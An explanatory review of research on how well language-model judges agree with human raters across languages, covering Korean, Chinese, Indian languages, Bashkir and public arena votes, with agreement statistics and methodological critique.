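To test whether judges notice false statements, Son and colleagues took answers that people had scored above 4 and had an annotator insert errors into 88 of them. One error changed the start of Japanese colonial rule from 1910 to 1110. Another swapped the descriptions of Korean and French gardens throughout a passage, attributing symmetrical Baroque design to Korea. Three reviewers then checked the altered answers. The researchers kept the 54 on which all three agreed and dropped the other 34 because the reviewers could not identify the errors.

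When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these answers one at a time, each pointed out the error in only 9 of the 54. Small changes were the hardest to catch. GPT-4o found one of the 34 errors that altered a word or so, and Claude found none. But Claude found six of the seven errors that affected a whole paragraph.

The judges did better when they saw the altered answer next to the original. GPT-4o preferred the original in 67% of cases and Claude in 69%. In their explanations, they named the real error 26 and 32 times, respectively, and invented a reason for preferring one answer in another 13 and 16 cases. The test was also unusually easy because the two texts were identical apart from the error, whereas in an ordinary comparison the wrong date would be one difference among hundreds.

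The judges also had trouble with answers that mixed other languages into the Korean. In a sample of about 376 scored answers, the researchers found 149 with foreign characters or sentences, including one that switched between Korean and English in nearly every phrase. They conclude that judges fail to penalize this properly, but their statistical test shows only that the gap between the judges' scores and people's followed a different pattern on these answers than on the rest. Among the four models they discuss in detail, the pattern differed most for EXAONE 3.0, whose developers trained it on both Korean and English.

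These judges are now two years old, and the later evidence on Korean is less direct. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had seven models check emotional-support dialogues against 12 criteria, each written in both Korean and English. Judges from different companies agreed with one another less when the criteria were in Korean (kappa of 0.687, against 0.745 in English). The 95% interval for the drop is 0.045 to 0.072, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the disagreement was on criteria that contained a negation, a condition or an exception.

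Han and Kim used no human labels, so they could measure only consistency. The judges agreed with each other more when given English criteria, but that doesn't show which version of the criteria would bring their judgments closer to those of Korean readers.

### Eight languages and a misleading percentage

In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners*, Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers judge each pair of answers, to avoid relying on one person's taste. They compared each model that listens to a spoken question and replies in text against a baseline that transcribes the question with the speech recognizer Whisper and passes the text to Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual chatbot. The language-model judge was Command A, made by Cohere, the company that also makes Aya Expanse.

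The human check covered Arabic, Chinese, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean, Portuguese and Turkish. The questions were machine-translated from English, and language experts corrected the translations where necessary. They edited 72% of the translations across the full benchmark and 86% of those into Chinese. The researchers combined the three human verdicts on each pair into a consensus and compared it with Command A's verdict.

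Agreement was 75.6% when the baseline faced Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, and 52.4% when it faced OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The judge looks far better in the first case, but kappa was almost the same in both. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows why:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

| | Qwen2.5-Omni | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75.6% | 52.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.186 | 0.185 |
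| Implied chance agreement | 70.0% | 41.6% |
| Agreement above chance | 5.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Most it could be above chance | 30.0 points | 58.4 points |

In both comparisons, the judge's agreement with people was a little under a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. Most of the 75.6% agreement would be expected by chance because one system won most of the time. For example, if there were no ties and both the judge and the people chose the baseline in 82% of pairs, chance agreement would be about 70%. A program that always chose the baseline would then match the people on 82% of pairs, more than Command A did.

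Ogunremi and colleagues call the low kappa an artifact of high chance agreement, caused by a severe difference in quality between the systems. That is reasonable for Qwen2.5-Omni but not for GPT-Audio, where chance agreement was only about 42%. For GPT-Audio, they also say that the answers were of similar quality and that the annotators often disagreed with one another. This second explanation is better, but the study does not report how often the annotators disagreed, so it is unclear whether any judge could have done much better.

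The study also doesn't report agreement by language. An average over eight languages could hide good agreement in Chinese and poor agreement in Korean, or the reverse, so although the study adds three readers per pair, it doesn't show how well the judge matched either group. The study concludes that the judge captures human preferences "to a reasonable extent". That may be true of the overall winner between two very unequal systems, but a kappa of 0.19 is weak support for the claim on individual pairs.

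### Definitions of new Korean words

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tests whether models can define recent Korean words and expressions, a narrower kind of knowledge. Korean speakers often form new words by keeping one syllable from each word of a phrase, as in *gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence. The paper collected 4,271 recent words and expressions and asked models to define them, either from the word alone or with a sentence that uses it. A judge then compared each definition with a reference and marked it exact, partial or wrong, rather than choosing between two answers.

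The judge was Claude Opus 5, except for definitions written by Claude models, which GPT-5.6 luna marked. A Korean language expert who is a native speaker marked 150 of the same definitions without seeing the judge's marks. The expert and the judge agreed on 81.3% of them (kappa 0.72). On whether a definition was exact or not, they agreed on 89.3% (kappa 0.77).

The raw agreement of 81.3% is only about six points above the 75.6% in the speech study, but kappa is almost four times as high. Kim and colleagues balanced their sample by the judge's marks, so no single mark dominated and chance agreement was about one third. This balance makes kappa more informative, but raw agreement may differ on the mix of answers that models normally produce.

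Agreement was 91% (kappa 0.85) for definitions written from the word alone and 72% (kappa 0.57) for definitions that drew on a usage sentence. The percentages are consistent with 75 definitions of each kind, which would put the 95% interval for the gap at roughly 7 to 31 points. A likely reason for the gap is that a model can infer part of a word's meaning from a sentence, and people can reasonably differ on whether a partly right definition is good enough. Without a sentence, a model's definition of a word it was not trained on tends to be plainly wrong, which is easier to agree on.

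Kim and colleagues also tested the candidate judges on 566 definitions whose correct mark was already known, and the judges marked 96% to 97% of them correctly. This is about seven points higher than their agreement with the expert on the same exact-or-not question, so clear-cut test cases evidently overstate a judge's accuracy here too.

The reference definition helps the judge a great deal. Without one, the commercial models in the study could define only 35% of words that appeared before their training data ended and 11% of later ones. A judge comparing two chatbot answers normally has no such definitions, although the surrounding text may help. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a similar test in Chinese, also supplies reference definitions for its 4,759 new words and compares its judge with human evaluation.

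### Chinese preferences

Chinese has larger sets of human comparisons. For *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,492 Chinese prompts, about half from public datasets and half from real users, with five answers to each. Annotators ranked the answers three at a time, with different people ranking overlapping groups. When their rankings formed a circle (A above B, B above C and C above A), a program treated the three answers as tied. This left about 17,600 pairs with a clear human preference.

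GPT-4o picked the preferred answer in 64.0% of pairs from the public prompts and 72.7% of pairs from real users. Both figures exclude ties, and both are lower than the 85% that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench, though the answers being judged were different. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores answers, on their own Chinese preference data, and it reached 85.7% and 83.2%. It may have learned their annotators' habits, since the annotators followed the same procedure for part of the training data as for the test pairs. Still, its accuracy shows that the human choices were fairly predictable and that GPT-4o missed some of the pattern in them.

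Judges do much worse when only taste separates the answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected stories, advertisements, speeches and other writing from 20 models and removed texts with serious grammatical errors, false facts or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Seven native Mandarin speakers with eight hours of training scored the Chinese texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too far apart. The dataset has 600 Chinese pairs and 1,200 English ones. As with KUDGE, the preferences come from scores given to each text separately.

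The 14 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, agreed with the human preference on an average of 52% of Chinese pairs and 55% of English pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues describe this as indistinguishable from chance, which is true of the average but not of every judge. The standard error with 600 pairs is about two points, so in Chinese Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 62.7%, was clearly better than chance and OpenAI's o3, at 42.0%, was clearly worse.

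The averages also hide a striking difference between kinds of writing:

| Average accuracy of the 14 judges | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional and communication texts | 37.5% | 59.6% |
| Fiction | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| All pairs | 52.0% | 55.5% |

On promotional texts, all 14 judges disagreed with the Mandarin speakers more often than they agreed with them, while on fiction all 14 agreed more often than not. The published percentages imply 118 promotional pairs and 172 fiction pairs in Chinese, so this pattern is unlikely to be noise. The judges seem to share preferences in advertisements and blog posts that the Mandarin speakers did not have, and a vote among several judges would not remove them. The results for Chinese poetry vary even more widely, but they come from only 11 pairs.

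Ying and colleagues found no consistent difference between the languages and attributed the gaps to individual models. But 12 of the 14 judges scored lower in Chinese, even though the typical human scores were further apart in Chinese (3 and 1) than in English (3 and 2). The language may not be the cause, since the texts and raters also changed. Tests that translate the same answers into Chinese can separate the effect of the language from that of the texts.

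Random human labels would also produce accuracy near 50%, but they can't fully explain it, because RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model that reasons before it chooses, matched 73.3% of the Chinese preferences. Its accuracy on promotional texts was only 56%.

Neither Chinese set comes with a figure for human–human agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It has roughly 2,400 Chinese and 840 Korean comparisons by fluent speakers who saw both answers side by side. Three to five people judged each pair, and agreement across the 13 languages was very high, at 0.857 on a version of kappa that counts small disagreements less than large ones. But the researchers calculated this after keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those were far apart, so a judge measured against 0.857 would be held to a higher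 standard than the original annotators met.

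## Indian languages, Bashkir and other languages with little training data

Models learn from a great deal of Korean and Chinese text but far less text in most other languages, so developers have more reason to doubt a model's judgments in those languages. They also have more reason to use a model as a judge, because expert raters are harder to find.

### Ten Indian languages

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human evaluations of answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts in each language instead of translating them from English. Half of the prompts are about health and finance, and the other half are about local culture. One Kannada prompt is about why film actors do not become prominent in Karnataka's politics as they do in neighbouring states.

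The raters were all native speakers who worked for Karya, a data company that focuses on rural and marginalized communities. They used a smartphone app that hid the models' names, and they recorded a spoken reason for each choice. Three raters judged each of 21,690 comparisons. The majority choice became the human verdict, and a three-way split counted as a tie. Three raters also scored each of 2,880 answers directly for language, quality and made-up facts. GPT-4 did both tasks with similar instructions. The table shows Fleiss's kappa.

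| | People with one another | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, all prompts | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise, cultural prompts | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct scoring, all prompts | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Direct scoring, cultural prompts | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct scoring, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 came close to the human level of agreement when it chose between two answers, but fell well short when it scored one answer at a time. It did worse on cultural prompts in both tasks. Its pairwise verdicts matched people's least often in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and its direct scores matched least often in Bengali and Odia. People's direct scores agreed with each other about equally well in every language, so Bengali and Odia answers were evidently no harder for people to score consistently.

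Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4 called ties less often than people did. When people had found made-up facts in both answers, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. Watts and colleagues read some of these cases and found that GPT-4 chose a winner even when both answers were gibberish. GPT-4 was also worse than people at detecting grammatical mistakes.

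### Rankings agreed better than verdicts

Watts and colleagues then built one leaderboard from the human evaluations and another from GPT-4's. Kendall's tau between the two averaged 0.76 for pairwise comparison and 0.65 for direct scoring, with large differences between languages:

| Language | Systems | Tau, pairwise | Tau, direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 13 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Malayalam | 14 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
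| Marathi | 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Odia | 14 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Kannada | 14 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Tamil | 14 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Telugu | 15 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Punjabi | 13 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 15 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

In Marathi, GPT-4's single verdicts were among the least reliable, but its ranking of the systems was close to the raters'. A tau of 0.82 means that they ordered only about 6 of the 66 pairs of systems differently. Each system met 11 opponents on 20 prompts, so its rank depends on at least 220 verdicts, and errors that favour neither side mostly cancel out over that many. The systems also differed widely in quality, with GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B usually at the top and three open models without special training in Indian languages at the bottom in every language.

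Agreement was poor for Bengali at both levels. With direct scoring, the judge and the raters put more than a quarter of system pairs in opposite orders. Errors that favour a particular system don't cancel out either. GPT-4, for example, ranked its own answers an average of 1.4 places higher than people did.

### Judges that agree with one another

A developer who distrusts one judge can ask several and rely on the verdicts they share, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, partly with 1,182 PARIKSHA answers in eight languages that three people had scored. They compared scores from five judges: GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama-3.3-70B. They used only direct scores in this part of the study because PARIKSHA's pairwise verdicts came from a single judge and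 their labels had a technical problem.

The measure subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and treats the results as an arrow with one coordinate for each answer. The angle between two raters' arrows is 0° if their scores rise and fall together exactly and 90° if the scores are unrelated. For a single criterion, the cosine of this angle is the size of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60°.

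The first three columns below show correlations from the study. The last column is the square root of the product of the first two. This is the correlation we would expect between a judge and a person if both groups were responding to the same underlying quality and each rater made independent random errors.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Expected if both saw the same quality |
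|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Made-up facts | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |

On linguistic acceptability, two judges agreed with each other as well as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as well. The judges must share a preference or blind spot that the people don't. Mukherjee and colleagues found that adding more judges moved the combined result toward the judges' consensus rather than the human one. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which they describe as the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

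They also point out a flaw in how researchers often compare judges with people. An average of several people's scores is easier to match than one person's because it contains less random error. When they compared the judges with the average of all three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. For a fair comparison, they set one person aside and measured both that person and the judges against the average of the other two. The judges were then further from the average than the person on every criterion, by 11° for linguistic acceptability, 9° for made-up facts and 4° for task quality.

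PARIKSHA's main figures have the same flaw. The 0.54 measures agreement between individual people, while the 0.49 measures GPT-4's agreement with the pooled verdict of three people. The real gap between GPT-4 and a person is therefore probably wider than 0.05.

Mukherjee and colleagues report one pairwise result, from a separate set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Over 2,430 pairs of answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people. They report no figure for agreement between people on this set, so some of the low agreement could be because the people disagreed with each other.

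### Bashkir

Bashkir is a Turkic language with official status in Bashkortostan, a republic of Russia, and language models have had very little of it in their training data. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, trained six models to write Bashkir and compared two ways of evaluating the results. Three small open judge models, which the researchers say were trained mostly on Russian and English, scored 126 texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and language correctness. The judge models also compared texts in pairs, with a control for presentation order. Three native speakers scored 100 texts on the same criteria.

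The table gives the judges' wins, losses and ties, followed by each group's average over the three criteria.

| Model | Judges' pairwise record | Judges' average score | Speakers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 16–0–20 | 2.61 | 3.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 18–0–16 | 2.62 | 2.52 |
| Phi-3-mini | 12–5–17 | 2.46 | 2.22 |
| DistilGPT2 | 9–4–21 | 2.36 | 1.75 |
| GPT-2 base | 1–23–14 | 2.41 | 1.68 |
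| GPT-2 medium | 1–25–12 | 2.06 | 1.36 |

The judges' pairwise ranking reverses only the top two models in the speakers' ranking, although Arabov and Khaybullina describe the two rankings as opposites. One other pair of models is tied, and Kendall's tau between the rankings is 0.80.

The small sample is enough to explain the reversal. If a tie counts as half a win, Mistral's win rate is 76% and YandexGPT's is 72%, and the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. Neither model lost a comparison, so the judges must have called any direct comparison between them a tie. The speakers' preference for YandexGPT is better supported because it was statistically significant on all three criteria, although it is based on only 11 texts per model.

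The researchers suggest that the judges may have favoured longer texts, but did not control for length or test this. YandexGPT never lost, so the judges never chose a longer Mistral text over a YandexGPT text. A preference for length could therefore have affected the ranking only through comparisons with the other four models.

A larger problem is that the judges scored the top two models almost equally. Their averages for YandexGPT and Mistral were 2.61 and 2.62, while the speakers' averages were 0.76 points apart. Across all models and criteria, the judges' averages ranged from 1.89 to 2.89, and the speakers' from 1.16 to 3.82.

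The judges did worst on language correctness, the criterion that depends most on knowing Bashkir. They rated GPT-2 base 2.66 and YandexGPT 2.56, while the speakers rated them 2.33 and 3.82. In a separate measurement, about 73% of GPT-2 medium's output was not in Bashkir. The speakers rated GPT-2 medium's language correctness more than two points below YandexGPT's, but the judges rated it only 0.4 points below.

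Over the 100 texts, the rank correlation between judges and speakers was 0.462 for grammar, 0.334 for coherence and 0.162 for language correctness. The last is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.35, so a weak relationship is possible and a strong one is unlikely. Disagreement among the speakers does not explain the low correlation, because they agreed well on this criterion (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77).

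A developer would have learned almost nothing from these three judges about which model wrote correct Bashkir. All three have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better.

### Judging low-resource languages through English

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), from the company RWS TrainAI, reports a more encouraging result. It tests translation in 29 languages besides English. A model translates an English sentence into another language, such as Tigrinya, and then back into English. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google act as judges, scoring from 1 to 5 how much of the original meaning survived.

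To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of these round trips without seeing the judges' scores. The correlation between the three judges' average score for each item and the three linguists' average was 0.80 for high-resource languages such as German and Japanese, 0.77 for a middle group and 0.78 for low-resource languages such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha. Burkert and colleagues say this directly addresses the concern that judges become unreliable in low-resource languages.

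But the judges compared one English sentence with another and never saw any Tigrinya. The linguists, who were native English speakers, did the same. The result shows that judges can compare English sentences equally well whichever language the text has passed through. This makes the method useful for testing translation, and Burkert and colleagues chose it because they consider judges unreliable at reading low-resource languages directly. It can't show whether the judges would agree with Tigrinya speakers about an answer in Tigrinya.

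Averaging also makes the agreement look stronger. One judge and one linguist correlated at about 0.65, compared with 0.71 for two linguists and 0.83 for two judges. Burkert and colleagues compare the 0.78 between averages with the 0.71 between individual linguists and conclude that the judges do at least as well. Mukherjee and colleagues warn about this mismatch between averages and individuals. If two linguists correlate at 0.71, the averages of two separate groups of three should correlate at about 3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71), or 0.88. The judges' 0.78 is reasonably close to that but below it.

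The researchers also drew equal numbers of items from each part of the judges' scale, although most round trips normally score near the top. A more varied sample tends to produce higher correlations.

Their other test is closer to what a judge of low-resource text has to do. They asked models whether single sentences contained a grammar or spelling mistake, using 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them faulty. The two best models were right about 68% of the time, and most were close to 50%, the rate for guessing. When models were wrong, they tended to accept faulty sentences. In a Fijian example, three of five models accepted a sentence that gave an object to the form of "eat" that can't take one.

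Models would do better on ordinary text than those percentages suggest, because linguists kept only sentences that had fooled at least two of five models. The percentages still show that models can miss mistakes that are obvious to a native speaker, even though the same models often translate well.

### One judge in 25 languages

The Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3 from Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measures whether a model gives the same verdict when only the language changes. It doesn't measure agreement with people, because the study had no human raters. Fu and Liu gave five models the same questions and answers in different languages, 25 in all, and asked whether each answer was correct or what grade it deserved from 1 to 5. To calculate kappa, they treated each model's verdicts in one language as coming from a separate rater.

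A judge may be consistent across languages and still be wrong in all of them, so *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports accuracy alongside the same measure. Its basic judge was most consistent on a general-knowledge test, with a kappa of 0.55, but only 56% of its verdicts there were correct. Its accuracy was 74% on a story-completion test where its kappa was only 0.24.

Kappa is also hard to interpret in Fu and Liu's study because the models judged reference answers from existing datasets, which were all supposed to be correct. On a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3.5 marked 97.7% of the answers correct, but its kappa was only 0.14. With so few "incorrect" verdicts, chance agreement is about 95%, so a kappa of 0.14 means that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa, 0.54, on a summarization test where its verdicts matched only about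 79% of the time.

However, some of the inconsistency is real. On maths problems, Llama-3.3's verdicts in two languages matched on only about 59% of answers, when 54% would be expected by chance. The average of 0.3 in the abstract is also higher than the averages in the detailed results, which are 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

Fu and Liu found that language-model judges' verdicts in low-resource languages such as Telugu matched their English verdicts less closely than their Spanish or German verdicts did. This is a concern because at least one of two conflicting verdicts on the same answer must be wrong. However, consistency with English verdicts doesn't measure how often Telugu speakers would agree with the judge.

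### How often researchers check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, the July 2026 survey, shows how little research there is on the question. It searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned language models as judges, 49 also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work. Of those, 33 used a model to evaluate text, including PARIKSHA and Fu and Liu's study, and only nine of the 33 used pairwise comparison or ranking. The search would miss a study of a single language whose abstract used none of the search terms, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

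At least 18 of the 33 studies compared the judge with human labels or gold labels. The survey counts a study even if it did this in only one language, so a study that checked its judge in German and then used it in ten other languages would count. Gold labels also may not reflect what native speakers prefer. The number of studies that checked the judge against native speakers of every language they used it for could therefore be much smaller.

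The survey also criticizes researchers for relying on a single judge and lists only one study that combined several. Given Mukherjee and colleagues' results, adding judges would help less than asking a few native speakers.

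## Public arena votes re-judged by 2026 models

Most of the studies so far recruited a few raters and gave them prompts that someone else had written. Public arenas collect far more votes, from people who ask their own questions, but researchers know much less about who those people are.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, hides the models' names until the visitor votes. Visitors can ask follow-up questions before choosing either answer, calling a tie or clicking "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't count toward the ranking. Visitors are unpaid and can leave without voting.

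Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue the conversation with two new models after voting, and both models receive the winning answer as part of that conversation. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, released a dataset of votes cast from April to July 2025. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session. The conversations are in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English. The dataset doesn't record voters' first languages, so we can't confirm that someone who writes in Korean is a native speaker, though they are probably fluent.

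### Five judges and 4,000 battles

In a preregistered study, Han and Kim had five judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons, or "battles", from this dataset. They kept only first votes on single-question conversations. They also dropped the 27% of remaining battles in which the voter called a tie or rejected both answers.

Han and Kim then chose nine systems with enough battles against one another to compare, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Of the 36 possible pairs, 33 had enough battles. The final sample has 2,156 battles in English, 1,471 in another identified language and 373 whose language was not identified. They had planned to use only English battles, but then only three pairs would have had at least 100 battles each.

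Each judge saw every battle in both orders. Before requesting these verdicts, the researchers fixed the prompt, the analysis code and four predictions:

- Judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems much as voters did. The thresholds were a median kappa below 0.6 and a median Kendall's tau above 0.8.
- A conclusion about which of two systems is better would match the voters' conclusion more often if judges from two different providers had both reached it.
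- A judge would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as human votes to identify the system that voters preferred.
- Judges would disagree with the same votes more often than they would if their disagreements were independent.

The prediction about rankings failed. The median kappa was 0.22, well below the threshold, but the median tau was only 0.67. The results supported the predictions about second providers and shared disagreement. The prediction about sample size held for four of the five judges.

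Han and Kim disclose two changes to the registered plan. They changed how a majority vote of the judges handles ties, which affects none of the four predictions. They also dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they did not open another hosting account. They had already seen the results of the three Anthropic judges by then, but including the sixth judge could not have made the failed prediction succeed, because even a perfect tau would have raised the median to only 0.78.

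### Results by judge

| Judge | Kappa | Ties called by judge | Agreement when judge picks a winner | Tau | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 14.9% | about 70% | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 17.5% | about 69% | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 13.3% | about 64% | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 11.6% | about 63% | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
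| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 22.1% | about 54% | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The last column covers the 23 system pairs on which voters had a statistically clear preference. A judge reaches a conclusion about a pair when the win rate it gives one system is clearly above or below 50%, and the conclusion is correct if it favours the system voters preferred. The fourth column is estimated from the published kappas and tie rates, as explained below.

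Haiku and Flash-Lite, both low-cost models, disagreed with nearly a third of individual votes but identified the voters' preferred system on 22 of 23 pairs. Most of their disagreements with voters cancelled out over the roughly 120 battles per pair.

Luna, also a low-cost model, was right on only half of its conclusions and ranked 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from voters. Han and Kim note that Luna ran without reasoning, which may have made it less accurate. But Haiku also ran without reasoning and Flash-Lite used a minimal setting, so using little or no reasoning does not always make a judge unreliable.

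The human ranking is itself uncertain. Voters had no clear preference on 10 of the 33 pairs, so even an excellent judge might order a few of them differently.

### Why kappa is so low

Part of the reason is that Han and Kim excluded battles that voters had called ties, but the judges could call ties, so every tie a judge called counts as a disagreement.

We can work out how much this matters. Suppose voters chose the left and right answers equally often, and a judge calls a tie in a share *t* of battles but matches the voter on all the others. Raw agreement is then 1 − *t* and chance agreement is (1 − *t*) / 2, which gives

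highest possible kappa = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

The limit is 0.74 for Flash-Lite, which called ties in 14.9% of battles, and 0.64 for Luna. A judge could therefore fall below the registered threshold of 0.6 with very few real disagreements.

Dividing each judge's kappa by its limit removes the effect of the ties and raises kappa from 0.30 to 0.41 for Flash-Lite and from 0.22 to 0.28 for Sonnet, the median judge. If the two verdicts are equally common, these figures mean agreement on about 70% and 64% of the battles where the judge picked a winner. The mismatch lowers kappa noticeably, but most of the disagreement is about which answer is better.

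GPT-4 agreed with 87% of Arena votes in 2023, excluding ties, but the systems in that test differed much more in quality than Han and Kim's nine, which were all capable models from 2025. On close pairs, GPT-4 also agreed with people only about 70% of the time, so the lower figures don't mean that judges have become worse.

The other problem is that each battle has only one person's vote. If 70% of readers would prefer the same answer in each battle, a judge that always picks that answer will still disagree with 30% of voters. Its kappa would be about 0.40 if there were only two possible verdicts. Nobody knows what share of readers would agree on these battles, so we can't say how close Flash-Lite is to the highest kappa a judge could reach.

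Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of judge and prompt wording rather than from a difference in taste. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared automatic scores with 4,676 votes from an earlier Arena dataset. Averaging the scores over variations in the judge and its prompt raised agreement from 67.0% to 72.5%, excluding ties.

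### English and other languages

Agreement was no worse outside English:

| Judge | Kappa, English | Kappa, other languages | Tau, English | Tau, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.292 | 0.325 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.284 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.180 | 0.221 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

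Four judges had a slightly higher kappa in the other languages, and Luna's was almost unchanged. The 95% margin on each difference is about 0.06, based on the formula for the standard error of kappa in the GPT-5-mini study. None of the differences is statistically clear, but the sample is large enough to make a drop larger than that margin unlikely. The comparison of English and Korean raters, with 98 pairs in each language, was too small to rule out a drop of 0.2.

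This is the strongest evidence so far that judges are not generally worse at matching people outside English. But the result combines all the other languages, so a serious failure in one with few battles would barely change the total. The voters and questions also differ between languages. If Korean visitors tended to ask questions with a clearer winner, agreement in Korean could be high even if the judge understood Korean less well.

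Kappa depended far more on the judge than on the language. It differed by at least 0.24 between Flash-Lite and Luna both in English and in the other languages, while no judge's kappa changed by more than 0.041 between the two groups.

### Why larger models matched voters less well

Opus and Sonnet are larger and more capable than Haiku, but they agreed with voters less often. Neither was less consistent than Haiku when the order of the answers was swapped, and Opus gave the same verdict in both orders on 89% of battles, the highest share of the five judges.

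Han and Kim suggest that larger models may apply different standards from casual voters, for example by giving more weight to correctness than presentation, but their data don't test this. They also found that both models favoured systems from their own provider more than voters did, while Haiku favoured its own provider's systems less than voters did.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people and judges also apply different standards to data-analysis reports. In 500 blind comparisons, people chose the report with more figures 13% more often than three judges did on average. In their explanations, the judges put more emphasis on validation and numerical consistency. These were long reports based on users' own data, so the same preferences may not apply to ordinary chat.

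A visitor who asks about a tax rule they don't know may well vote for a confident, well-laid-out answer that is wrong over a plain one that is right. A judge that detects the error will then disagree with the vote. But the visitor knows what they wanted to find out and whether the answer was pitched at the right level, which the judge has to infer. Votes measure what visitors preferred, so someone would have to check the disputed answers to find out whether Opus judges worse than Haiku.

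Larger models sometimes match voters better than smaller ones do. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tested eight open-weight judges, including two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4, on older Arena votes. In both families the larger model had the higher kappa. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) measured how judgments varied with an answer's length, creativity and use of bold text, and found that GPT-4.1 differed less from Arena voters than the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano did. Han and Kim's result may therefore be specific to their judges.

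### Confirming a result with a second judge

A developer without human votes might repeat a test with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this approach with their three low-cost judges, each from a different provider.

On average, 80% of the conclusions from a single judge matched the voters', compared with 90% of those that two judges shared. The 95% interval for the gain is 5 to 19 points. All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's errors:

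| Source of the conclusion | Correct | Pairs with a conclusion, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 | 23 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 | 23 |
| Luna alone | 7 | 14 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 22 | 23 |
| Haiku and Luna | 7 | 8 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 7 | 8 |

Checking Luna's conclusions with Haiku removes six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions and none of the correct ones. A developer who starts with Haiku and checks with Luna loses 15 correct conclusions and still keeps Haiku's only wrong one. Checking Haiku with Flash-Lite changes nothing, because both make the same mistake on the same pair.

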